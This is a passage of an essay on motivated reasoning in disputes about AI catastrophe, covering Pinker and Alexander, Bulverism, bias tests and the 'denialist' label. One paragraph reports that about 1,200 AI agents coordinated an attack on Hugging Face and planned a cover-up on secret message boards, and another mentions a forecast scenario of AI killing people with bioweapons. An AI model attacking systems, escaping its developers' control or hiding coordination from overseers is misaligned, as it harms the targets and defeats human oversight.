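| Test | Amodei's worry | LeCun's lack of worry |
|---|---|---|
| Do people without a company hold the belief? | Yes, including Bengio and many other academics | Yes, including most superforecasters and many academics |
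| Did he hold it before he had the motive? | Yes, before he worked in technology | He held it before he ran his present company, but he worked for Meta then |
| Would the belief serve the motive? | Doubtful, since it invites restrictions on his products | Probably, since public fear could lead to restrictions |

LeCun does worse than Amodei on the second and third tests. Field was already describing LeCun's estimate as effectively zero in January 2025, but LeCun had a financial interest in AI then too, as Meta's chief AI scientist. He does better on the first test, because many people with nothing to gain reach a similar conclusion. So money may be affecting his opinion, but it isn't needed to explain it.

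Field's survey also roughly tests whether income generally makes AI experts skeptical. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If industry pay caused much of the skepticism, the gap should be larger. But only 18 respondents worked in industry, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect, and a gap this small could also be due to chance.

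Professional identity needs a different comparison, because academics have it too. Bengio thinks his own avoidance came from love of his work, and he would have had that motive at any university. Most superforecasters have never worked on AI, so they don't have this motive, yet they are more skeptical than the experts. Attachment to a career in AI therefore can't be the main reason for skepticism overall, though it may still have been a reason for Bengio's.

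### Do opposing sides have equal amounts of bias?

Nobody has measured whether skeptics or concerned people are more prone to motivated reasoning about AI, but psychologists have argued over the same question about liberals and conservatives. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a 2019 review by Ditto and colleagues, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Both groups judged information more favourably when it suited their own side, to almost the same degree.

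In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this result doesn't show that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that most of the 51 experiments weren't designed to compare liberals with conservatives, and used topics and materials that would make a difference hard to find. They also objected that the experiments had no standard for the right answer, so two groups could show equal gaps even if only one was reasoning correctly from its prior beliefs.

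Six years later, researchers who disagreed about the answer designed a test together. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, began with 44 ways of measuring how rigid people's beliefs are. The only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for or against it. The team then asked about 2,000 Americans to rate political statements and sources of information, and used the ratings to select matched pairs of statements, one appealing to liberals and one to conservatives, and sources that both groups trusted about equally.

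The two main studies had 6,181 participants. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. If rigidity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid than moderates, though not on every measure. Bowes and colleagues think such small effects don't support broad claims about ideology and rigidity.

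If disputes about AI resemble political ones, you could infer almost nothing about how rigid someone is from which side they are on. But the disputes may differ, because most liberals and conservatives have held their political views for years, whereas many AI skeptics have hardly thought about the subject. Repeating the study for AI would also be hard. Researchers would need matched pairs of claims that are equally well supported and equally unwelcome to each side, and the two sides disagree about what is well supported.

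An observer who belongs to one side may also overlook their own bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves as better than average read an explanation of how this bias works, and most still said their ratings were accurate. So learning about motivated reasoning may mainly help people find it in their opponents.

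Meindertsma and Ivanov warn readers that the other camp's faults are easier to see, and they guess that two skeptics would find plenty to say about worried people's delusions. To apply this, Nadia could write the list of signs for skeptics and Ruth the one for worried people. Each could then cross out any sign that she thinks a reasonable person on her own side would often show.

Even then, the results might differ. Suppose that 30% of skeptics and 15% of concerned people are motivated, or the other way round. An observer who judges everyone by the same standard should then find twice as many cases on one side, and if she adjusts her questions until the totals match, she will hide a real difference. But in the example of the two questions about refusing to read, the difference came from the question. She can't tell from the totals alone whether a difference is real or comes from the question,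 so before she trusts a lopsided result she has to check that both sides had the same chance to show the sign.

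## What do the signs show in the dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander?

In autumn 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, two well-known writers who agree about most things, argued in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Pinker is a Harvard psychology professor who studies language, and he expressed doubts about AI catastrophes in one of his popular books, *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast in the form of a story, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

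### From a challenge to a long reply

On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people worried about AI "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lifestyles.

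Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and that their results depend on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, and didn't find it edifying even though his side won. He approved of bets, but thought they should be about predictions that people can check. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity.

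Pinker also defended his arguments. He thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the paperclip machine.

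Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He gives a deliberately simple answer to the argument about intelligence. He says that in the ordinary sense of the word, OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just below the human level.

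On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the passage in "AI 2027" where an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

Hollis Robbins judged the dispute in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Pinker dismissed numerical estimates of AI risk as "moods with decimal points". He also argued that we have some protection because AI relies on chips and electricity made by people, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control. Robbins adds that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, so they disagree about less than their tone suggests.

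### What the declined debate shows

Pinker turned down a format but was willing to discuss the subject. He had already discussed AI by email in 2022 with Alexander, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others, as Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. He also discussed it by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. He then answered Alexander twice, the second time in an essay that takes 52 minutes to read.

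A skeptic who distrusts debates for the reasons Pinker gave would have declined whether or not he wanted to avoid the argument, so Pinker's refusal is almost no evidence of avoidance. Alexander, who is on the other side, distrusts debates too. Anyone who counts the refusal against Pinker also has to count his written replies in his favour. His appearance on a podcast four days after the long reply is weaker evidence of openness, because the episode's title, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), doesn't suggest a hostile host.

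Alexander didn't avoid his opponent's arguments either. He addressed them in the order Pinker listed them, though he said he did so out of obligation and would have found it more satisfying to watch Pinker squirm on a stage.

Both men like bets, and they could bet on whether an AI system will match a typical employee of an AI company by a certain date. A bet on human extinction wouldn't work, because nobody could collect if it happened. If one of them proposed clear terms and the other rejected every version without suggesting a better one, that would be stronger evidence of motivated avoidance than the declined debate.

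### How closely each man checks the other side's forecasts

In his November reply, Pinker points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that "AI 2027" had called it the modal year, meaning the most likely one. He also reports that the paper's median estimates were somewhat later. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier stage of the story. A hurried reader could easily think that "AI 2027" predicted extinction in 2027.

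A modal year is also a weaker commitment than it sounds. Imagine a forecaster who gives these chances for the arrival of an AI system that can take over AI research. (The figures are invented.)

| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |

If the forecaster gives no later year more than 10%, 2027 is her most likely year, yet she thinks there is a 75% chance that the system won't arrive by the end of 2027. Suppose a skeptic puts that chance at 99%, and an observer starts out trusting the two equally. If the system does arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.01, or 25, and the observer's confidence in the forecaster should rise from 50% to 96%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.75/0.99, or 0.76, and that confidence should fall from 50% to 43%, so an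 uneventful 2027 would count against a forecast like hers without refuting it.

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. The group expected an AI system that matches the staff of an AI company to arrive sometime in 2027 if development continued on its current path. It is too early to call that forecast a failure, and critics can check it because the group gave a date.

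Others outside the dispute share Pinker's dislike of extinction probabilities. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford mocks such estimates as a way of making up a number when the question is too complicated. But this objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so anyone who accepts it can't claim to know that the probability is tiny.

Pinker calls most of the scenarios preposterous, which is different from saying that the total risk is negligible. Suppose there are 40 detailed scenarios in which AI kills everyone, at most one of which can come true, and each has a 0.5% chance. Pinker could reasonably call every one of them preposterous, but together they would add up to 20%, which is Alexander's lower figure. To defend that figure, Alexander would need a reason to think that there are that many separate ways for AI to kill everyone, or that a few of them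 are much more likely than 0.5%.

We would expect any skeptic who thinks an alarming forecast is probably wrong to read it closely. It would help to know how Pinker treats reassuring numbers. If he objects to precision, he should object to the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, which has two decimal places, at least as much as to "one in five".

Alexander is willing to criticise people on his own side, even when it annoys them. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who also thinks AI might kill everyone, attacks him for opposing campaigners who focus on persuading people to stop building AI. Mowshowitz considers many of Alexander's claims poor by Alexander's own standards. But this disagreement was about strategy, and someone can be strict about strategy while accepting weak evidence of danger.

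Alexander's argument from one GPT model to the next suggests a better test. Someone could argue in the same way that each generation has behaved better than the last, so GPT-9 will behave better than GPT-6. Alexander might have a good reason to trust the trend in his own argument more, for instance that a more capable system could hide its bad behaviour. But if he rejected the other argument only because nobody should extend a trend that far, he would have to reject his own for the same reason.

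Aaronson said that in 2022 he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders. Each side gave more weight to the evidence that fitted its view. Their different expectations could explain this, even if neither side was swayed by what it wanted to be true.

### Whether the objections have changed

Pinker has been making his central objection, which concerns mechanisms, since at least 2022, when he debated it with Scott Aaronson. The New Savanna blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects it with his research on the detailed mechanisms behind regular and irregular verbs. In comments reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he also complained that worried people pile one dubious assumption on another in a long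 chain of abstract reasoning. He clearly didn't invent the objection about mechanisms in response to Alexander's challenge. It has an obvious source in his work, since a scientist who has spent decades studying how minds solve particular problems would naturally distrust talk of intelligence in general.

But Pinker may have changed what he concludes from the objection. Alexander says that in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making elementary mistakes. In the September letter, Pinker uses the objection against the idea of an all-knowing machine. Even a model that far outperforms people isn't all-knowing, so no advance in AI so far could refute this later claim. If Alexander has understood the 2022 guess correctly, this looks like a retreat to a weaker claim, which people make both when they learn from a mistake and when they want to protect a conclusion.

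A prediction that could turn out wrong would help to decide between these. If intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, we might expect improvement at one task to bring little improvement at unrelated ones. Alexander replies that the AI systems that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He adds that psychologists find a general factor behind different mental abilities in people, and that researchers have found something similar in rats and primates.

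This is good evidence that abilities tend to improve together, but there is more than one possible explanation. Each new generation of AI generally gets more data and computing power, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once. The correlation is also irrelevant to Pinker's other point, that a system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Samir, the economist who expects self-improving AI to wait for slow experiments, could accept all of Alexander's evidence and keep his objection.

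Alexander's main argument has also stayed the same since 2022, when he said larger models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes. His stated reason for the challenge is less consistent. In September he asked Pinker to defend his position against someone who would push back, and in October he said he hadn't proposed the debate to seek truth. But his first post began with a complaint about insults, so he probably didn't invent the grievance after Pinker declined.

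### Anger and the charge of personal attack

Robbins's narrator complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man". Each man's manner is not much evidence of how he reached his view. Alexander's October letter is visibly angry, though he expresses the anger through jokes, including one that he proposed a debate because California law forbids duels. Pinker's September letter is friendly and apologetic.

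Alexander says he is angry about insults, and there were many at the time. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how industry insiders and political groups helped spread a wave of attacks in September on people who warn about AI. Some attackers accused those people of running a paid influence campaign. Nine days after his letter to Pinker, Alexander answered a related charge, that the warnings serve AI companies. Someone in his position could be furious whether or not his beliefs about AI were well founded.

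Pinker denies attacking anyone, saying that he never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person. But Alexander had accused him of boosting other people's attacks as well as making his own, and had complained about the treatment of people worried about AI risk in general. Pinker could have been polite to Alexander and still have shared posts that insulted people who agree with Alexander. Someone could settle this by checking Pinker's posts and reposts.

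Pinker's 2023 comments are a borderline case. He wrote that the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit he meant was stringing together doubtful assumptions, which is a fault in reasoning and fair to criticize. The remark about membership doesn't identify an error in any argument.

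Alexander once gave different advice about Pinker, in a passage included in a collection of quotations titled *Steven Pinker*. He tells readers who have lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect is beside the point, and that they should treat him as a "black box" that produces arguments for them to evaluate. By that standard, whether Pinker has behaved honourably has no bearing on whether he is right about intelligence. Alexander partly follows this advice in the October letter, where he addresses the arguments before Pinker's honour.

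Even if Pinker did spread insults, that wouldn't show that he avoids the arguments, since people also insult opponents whose arguments they have studied and rejected. As with LeCun, we would learn more from how each man reacts when someone he respects reaches the conclusion he finds unwelcome. For Pinker, that person could be a psychologist who thinks AI might kill everyone, and for Alexander, an AI safety researcher who has become much less worried.

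### The predictions of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Alexander argues that Pinker has repeatedly doubted that AI would keep improving, and dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In the 2022 debate, Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would get this right, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023, Pinker observed that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By October 2026, Alexander could reply that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

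If Pinker meant these remarks as forecasts of AI's abilities, they were badly wrong, and Alexander's were right. The obvious inference is that Pinker underestimated AI. The superforecasters also underestimated it, and their work on AI risk was hard to explain as avoidance. Alexander calls Pinker "stubborn" here, which describes how Pinker holds his view but not why he holds it.

Pinker's 2022 remark may not quite have been a forecast. Alexander himself says that Pinker didn't think intelligence was a meaningful way to approach the question. Someone can deny that GPT-4 will be "more intelligent" in any useful sense and still expect it to do more sums correctly. If that was Pinker's view, the sums don't refute him, but he needs to say what result would. If he did expect the mistakes to continue, his estimate of the risk should have risen at least a little when they stopped, unless something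 else lowered it. We can't tell from the word "preposterous" whether his estimate rose. We would need to know how likely he would have said catastrophe was in 2018, in 2022 and today, or at least whether he is more worried than he was.

Alexander also picked the three remarks himself, from years of Pinker's comments on AI. A fair count would include any predictions Pinker got right and any Alexander got wrong.

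Alexander's success in 2022 is a good reason to trust his predictions about the abilities of future models. It is a weaker reason to trust his estimate of the probability of extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems acquire and whether people keep control of them. A model's ability to add up trophies correctly provides little evidence about either.

It is unclear from Alexander's estimates whether he updates on new evidence. Pinker takes "one in five" from Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (11 June 2026) and "one in three" from another essay, while Robbins gives Alexander's figure as 25% to 30%. The figures could differ because Alexander responded to new evidence, because he was answering a slightly different question each time, or because of the kind of mood that Pinker complains about. Alexander could show which by listing his estimates with their dates and saying what changed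 his mind each time.

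## If a motive is found, does it count against the belief?

Suppose Piet, who sells AI tutoring software, writes to his brother that he can't afford to believe in AI risk, and an observer sees the message. She has good evidence that his dismissal is motivated, but she has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous. If she concludes that it must be because Piet's reason for denying it is poor, she commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin.

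### Bulverism

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis met a version of this mistake so often that he invented a name for it. In his essay *Bulverism* (1944), five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers that he says so because he is a man. Ezekiel realises that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong and explain how he became so silly. (His father is right about triangles.)

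Lewis contrasts this with checking a bank balance. A man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. She has to work through the sum herself, because studying his character won't settle the matter. His wishes are irrelevant if the sum is correct, though they may help explain an error. A comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's point that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. So finding a wish behind someone's belief doesn't mean he lacks a good reason for it.

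People look for motives behind worry about AI as well as behind skepticism. *Suppose that what's going on is, lots of very smart people have preverbal trauma* discusses the idea that early trauma causes fears about AI. One commenter accepted that psychological appeal might draw some individuals into AI safety, but doubted that this explained why the field exists or gave grounds to question its predictions.

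Lewis's rule works well when the friend can see the accounts. If the man wants a loan and won't show her the books, she has only his word, and it matters whether he is desperate for money. Most people are in her position when experts argue about AI. *Defense against discourse* describes how the writer Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists into social groups with different incentives and hardly engaged with their arguments. The post calls this approach "sad but reasonable", though its author used to find it annoying. Looking at incentives is a reasonable way to choose whom to believe, but it can't show that any of the futurists' arguments fail.

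### What Piet says and what he repeats

A head teacher who is thinking of buying Piet's software asks him whether the warnings about AI have any merit. He says he has looked into the arguments and they are weak. He then repeats a point he once heard from Ruth, the control engineer, that a system won't resist being switched off just because staying on would be useful to it.

His verdict is testimony, so its value depends on how he would have answered if the arguments were strong. Suppose the head teacher starts out thinking the arguments are as likely to be weak as strong. (The figures are invented.)

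| | Says "weak" if they are weak | Says "weak" if they are strong | Her estimate that they are weak, after hearing "weak" | Her estimate that they are weak, after hearing "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested reader | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Piet | 96% | 80% | 55% | 17% |

If she took Piet for a disinterested reader and then learns what he sells, she should go from 80% back to 55%. She shouldn't go below 50%, because Piet would still be slightly more likely to call the arguments weak if they were weak than if they were strong. Discovering a motive takes away evidence she thought she had, but it doesn't give her evidence that the arguments are strong. The last column shows that if Piet admitted the arguments were strong, his word would count for slightly more than a disinterested reader's, because he would be speaking against his own interest.

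Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI are less reliable commentators because of their jobs. But an employee's warning deserves extra weight if the job tempts them to call their products safe, and less if it tempts them to exaggerate how powerful the products are, as Ball believes it does.

Ruth's objection needs no such discount, because the head teacher can examine the step from "useful" to "will happen" herself or ask someone who knows how AI systems are trained. Piet's interest doesn't make that step any stronger or weaker than it was when Ruth questioned it. His interest matters only because he chose which argument to repeat and may have left out the replies to it, so she should look for them.

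### Good reasons held for bad ones

Piet's own belief can be unjustified even if Ruth's objection is sound. Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief (propositional justification) from properly basing the belief on those reasons (doxastic justification). Carter and McKenna use this distinction in *Skepticism Motivated*. In one of their examples, Rae irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same three in a Frenchman's. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but Carter and McKenna conclude that she isn't justified, because she accepts that evidence only on account of the author's nationality.

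Piet resembles Rae. Ruth once rejected an optimistic essay about AI because it relied on the same step. If Piet would have accepted that step in the essay and forwarded it to his investors, he accepts Ruth's objection because of the conclusion it supports. In that case his belief isn't justified, but this doesn't weaken the objection itself.

Carter and McKenna think many people hold true beliefs this way. They describe a student, Tim, who accepts sound climate science because everyone around him approves of it. Deferring to recognised authorities is usually sensible, but Carter and McKenna say that whether it is in Tim's case depends on why he defers. If he thinks the authorities are likely to be right, he has a good reason, but sharing their values gives him none on a factual question. A skeptic who trusts colleagues because they have studied AI therefore has a better reason than one who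 trusts them because they dislike the same campaigners. The same is true of a worried person who trusts her friends.

A third character, Diane, believes the climate science because the evidence convinces her. Then she reads the research on motivated reasoning and realises that she may not know why she finds the evidence convincing. She can't rule out that she is another Tim. On some theories of justification, this doubt could remove her belief's justification, although she did nothing wrong. Carter and McKenna don't insist on this result, and they accept that real people's reasons are more complicated than Tim's or Diane's. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, raises a similar challenge to beliefs that would do a person almost no harm if they were wrong, but that other people judge her for holding. Most people's views about AI catastrophe fit that description, whichever side they take.

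Katia Vavova, whom Carter and McKenna quote, offers a more forgiving rule. A person who learns that something irrelevant influenced her belief must revise it only to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. If Piet admits to himself that sales shaped his opinion, he has reason to distrust the way he formed it, because what sells software has little to do with what is safe. He should reassess the arguments, but he has no reason to jump to the opposite conclusion.

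### Four ways to decide that an opponent is biased

All this assumes that the observer has correctly identified a motive. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how people reach that conclusion about someone who disagrees with them but seems equally capable and well informed. Nadia, who is worried about AI, could use any of four methods to judge whether Ruth has such a motive.

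Nadia might reason that the risk is serious, so Ruth must be wrong, and that because Ruth is clever and has read the same essays, only bias can explain her mistake. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it, because it would let Nadia dismiss anyone who disagreed with her, including people who know far more than she does. Ruth could use the same reasoning against Nadia.

Nadia would have a stronger case if the evidence were so strong that any fair person had to accept it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues this way about the Flat Earth Society, whose cleverer members know about the photographs from space and still think the Earth is flat. Ballantyne accepts the method but thinks it has few uses. Neither side has evidence that strong about an AI catastrophe.

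She could also point to a known source of bias. Suppose a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of who played better. But he might also be a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouritism. You would need to have looked for facts like that before discounting his opinion, and Ballantyne doubts that people usually do when they already think their opponent is wrong. He also cites research showing that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are.

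Anyone who discounts a belief because its holder has a motive may have to discount their own side's beliefs too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and complained that it relied on vague theory, parables and analogies. The reviewers have an obvious interest in finding the book weak. But Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on the claim in its title, so anyone who discounts the reviewers' word because of their interest has to discount Yudkowsky and Soares's word too. Readers can still check whether the book contains evidence or only parables.

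Finally, Nadia could argue that one of them must be biased and she knows she isn't, so it must be Ruth. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defends a version of this argument, though he admits it makes him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne's reply relies on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. He compares Nadia to a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen ruins people's judgment without their noticing. The pilot shouldn't trust her fuel calculations, however sound they seem, until she has checked an oxygen meter. Nadia can't check herself for bias in the same way by introspection. Arguing against her own view might help, but psychologists have found that people who try hard to do this often end up surer that they were right.

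Ballantyne concludes that people can dismiss their opponents less often than they would like, and should therefore hold controversial views with less confidence. Thomas Kelly, who defended some one-sided searching for flaws, argues in *Bias Defended* that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist this pressure to lower their confidence. Ruth may be in that stronger position, but feeling clear-headed doesn't show that she is, because a pilot short of oxygen can feel as clear-headed as one with plenty. She still needs some evidence about whether she is biased.

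Ballantyne thinks some diagnoses are easy, such as those of Aksel's father and of climate researchers with strong financial incentives from the oil industry. A company's assurance that its own AI product is safe seems about as easy to diagnose. An engineer like Ruth, who has nothing to sell, would be much harder to diagnose.

### Is it fair to call skeptics deniers?

"Denial" can mean a refusal to face something painful, which is a claim about a person's psychology. Public health researchers use "denialism" to mean a set of tactics. Diethelm and McKee give the standard criteria in *Denialism* (2009). They adopt Mark and Chris Hoofnagle's definition, which says that denialists use rhetoric to create the appearance of a legitimate debate where there is none, in order to reject a claim on which scientists have reached a consensus. Denialists' motives can include greed, faith and eccentricity,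 so calling someone a denialist doesn't imply that they are afraid.

Denialists use some or all of five tactics together. The last column below is an assessment of whether an observer could recognise each tactic if experts were divided.

| Tactic | An example from Diethelm and McKee | Recognisable without a consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Alleging a conspiracy | Tobacco companies attributed research on smoking to an "anti-smoking industry" | Yes |
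| Using fake experts | Philip Morris recruited scientists to counter evidence on second-hand smoke | Hardly, because a fake expert is hard to tell from a real one who dissents |
| Selecting evidence | Campaigners against vaccines kept citing one study of 12 children | Only if the observer knows what the rest of the evidence looks like |
| Demanding the impossible | Climate deniers objected that nobody kept accurate temperature records before the thermometer | Sometimes |
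| Misrepresentation and bad logic | Pro-smoking groups compared their opponents to Nazis because Hitler opposed smoking | Yes |

Dismissing AI risk doesn't meet the definition of denial, because experts haven't reached a consensus on the chance of catastrophe. In surveys of AI researchers, the typical estimate is a few per cent and individual answers vary widely. *The Subterranean War on Science*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, adds that publishing dissenting views in the peer-reviewed literature isn't denial, so the label doesn't apply to skeptics who make their case there.

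Some of the tactics are still worth pointing out wherever they occur. The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* reports that Donald Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and described efforts to restrict AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. He offered no evidence of a plot. An observer can criticise that accusation without calling everyone who doubts the risk a denier.

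How people use the label "denialist" also matters. Diethelm and McKee recommend that scientists stop debating denialists on the subject and expose their tactics instead. This makes sense against a tobacco company trying to keep a settled question open. But if the question really is open, scientists who followed this advice would lose a chance to find out that they themselves were wrong.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likens AI risk denial to climate denial and thinks people should call it out as they do denial in history, healthcare and biology. He defines it as denial or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But the consensus he describes is largely that of the AI safety community and the signatories of several open letters. People often join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence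 than agreement among climate scientists.

Yampolskiy doubts that other AI researchers are the right experts on AI risk, and compares them to someone who knows all about cement but nothing about where to put emergency exits. The comparison is a fair warning against treating skill at building AI as proof of skill at judging its dangers, but it doesn't show that safety researchers judge those dangers correctly.

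However, Yampolskiy concedes that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test machines that don't exist. He would use "denial" for people who deny risks from existing AI systems. Most arguments about extinction concern future systems, so by his own definitions the people who reject them are skeptics. He also describes such people as smart and ethical. He discusses their conflicts of interest before their arguments, the order Lewis complained about, but he then answers the arguments one by one.

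The evidence about existing systems has grown since then. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, describes how some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Someone who insists that AI agents never escape their developers' control is now denying documented events. A person can accept these events and still think extinction very unlikely, but she should explain what she makes of them.

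In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects to the label "denialist" in a dispute about what AI can do. He was answering an essay by Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI. Rosenberg had argued that people who call AI output "slop" or say that progress has stalled are in the first stage of grief, because they fear losing their intellectual supremacy to machines. Stevens replies that this argument shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary response to discomfort. He also says that calling critics denialists lets people avoid answering them.

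Stevens is right about the label, although the claim that AI progress had stalled was badly wrong. What AI systems have done since is much more convincing evidence of that than a theory about grief. Stevens has also written that software provides evidence for intelligent design in living things, a view that biologists overwhelmingly reject. A reader might trust him less on biology as a result, but his distinction between denial and denialism doesn't depend on his credibility.

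### The same labels in reverse

Skeptics have their own labels for worry about AI, and Yampolskiy collects dozens of them, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "alarmism". The comparison to religion may describe how some worried people behave, such as following prophets and talking about the end of the world. But people can treat a true belief religiously, and the comparison doesn't identify a false step in the argument for AI risk.

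The charge of conspiracy has the same weakness. The management professor Benjamin Dow points out in his Skeptic article that organisations sometimes do plot in secret, so conspiracy theories aren't false by definition. They become a problem when believers let a plot explain everything and treat contrary evidence as more proof of it. By that standard, it is reasonable to suspect that AI companies exaggerate for profit, but not to assume that every independent scientist who shares their worry is part of the plot.

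Some critics in September 2026 called concern about AI safety a "psyop", a covert campaign to manipulate the public. Johnston replied with *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an investigation of the critics, though he accepted that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve scrutiny. The next month, Talking Points Memo published *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*. Lewis had predicted that each side in a dispute would use Bulverism as a weapon, and that this would discredit reason itself. A reader could learn a lot from both investigations about who funds whom without learning anything new about whether people can control advanced AI.

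### When a diagnosis is useful

Motives are still worth asking about. The head teacher who can't assess the arguments has to decide whom to trust, and she should prefer a source who would have told her if the news were bad. Since Piet has an interest in the answer and she can ask someone who doesn't, she doesn't need to prove that he is biased.

Motives also matter when people decide how to spend their time. If Nadia has one free evening and thinks there is a 60% chance that Piet is avoiding the argument, she can sensibly talk to Ruth instead. If she is wrong about Piet, he misses one conversation. The same estimate would be a poor basis for telling his customers that he is in denial, because the accusation could damage his reputation and would have a 40% chance of being false.

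Diagnosing a motive can also help in deciding how to talk to someone. Samir already accepts a 4% chance of catastrophe but can't bear to think about it, so another argument for it won't help him. Something he could do about the risk might. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of self-worth, and that people who feel secure in their worth are more open to such information. The experiments on self-affirmation give that idea only mixed support, but it is easy to avoid belittling someone. Nadia can keep her theory about Samir to herself and ask him what he would want to know if he had to plan for the 4%.

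## Which tests separate the two better than the signs do?

When a skeptic closes a book on AI risk, an observer can't see what he would have done if the conclusion had suited him. Some tests come closer to showing this, either by changing what a person stands to gain while the evidence stays the same or by making him commit to a standard before he sees it.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment of the first kind. Participants judged how likely they were to be dealing with a particular urn. In one part they had no reason to prefer either answer, and in another the payoffs favoured one urn. The payoffs carried no information about the urns, so any effect they had on beliefs came from the motive. That effect was 6.5 percentage points larger among participants who tended to adopt whichever explanation best fitted the evidence than among those who weighed the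 competing explanations by the rules of probability.

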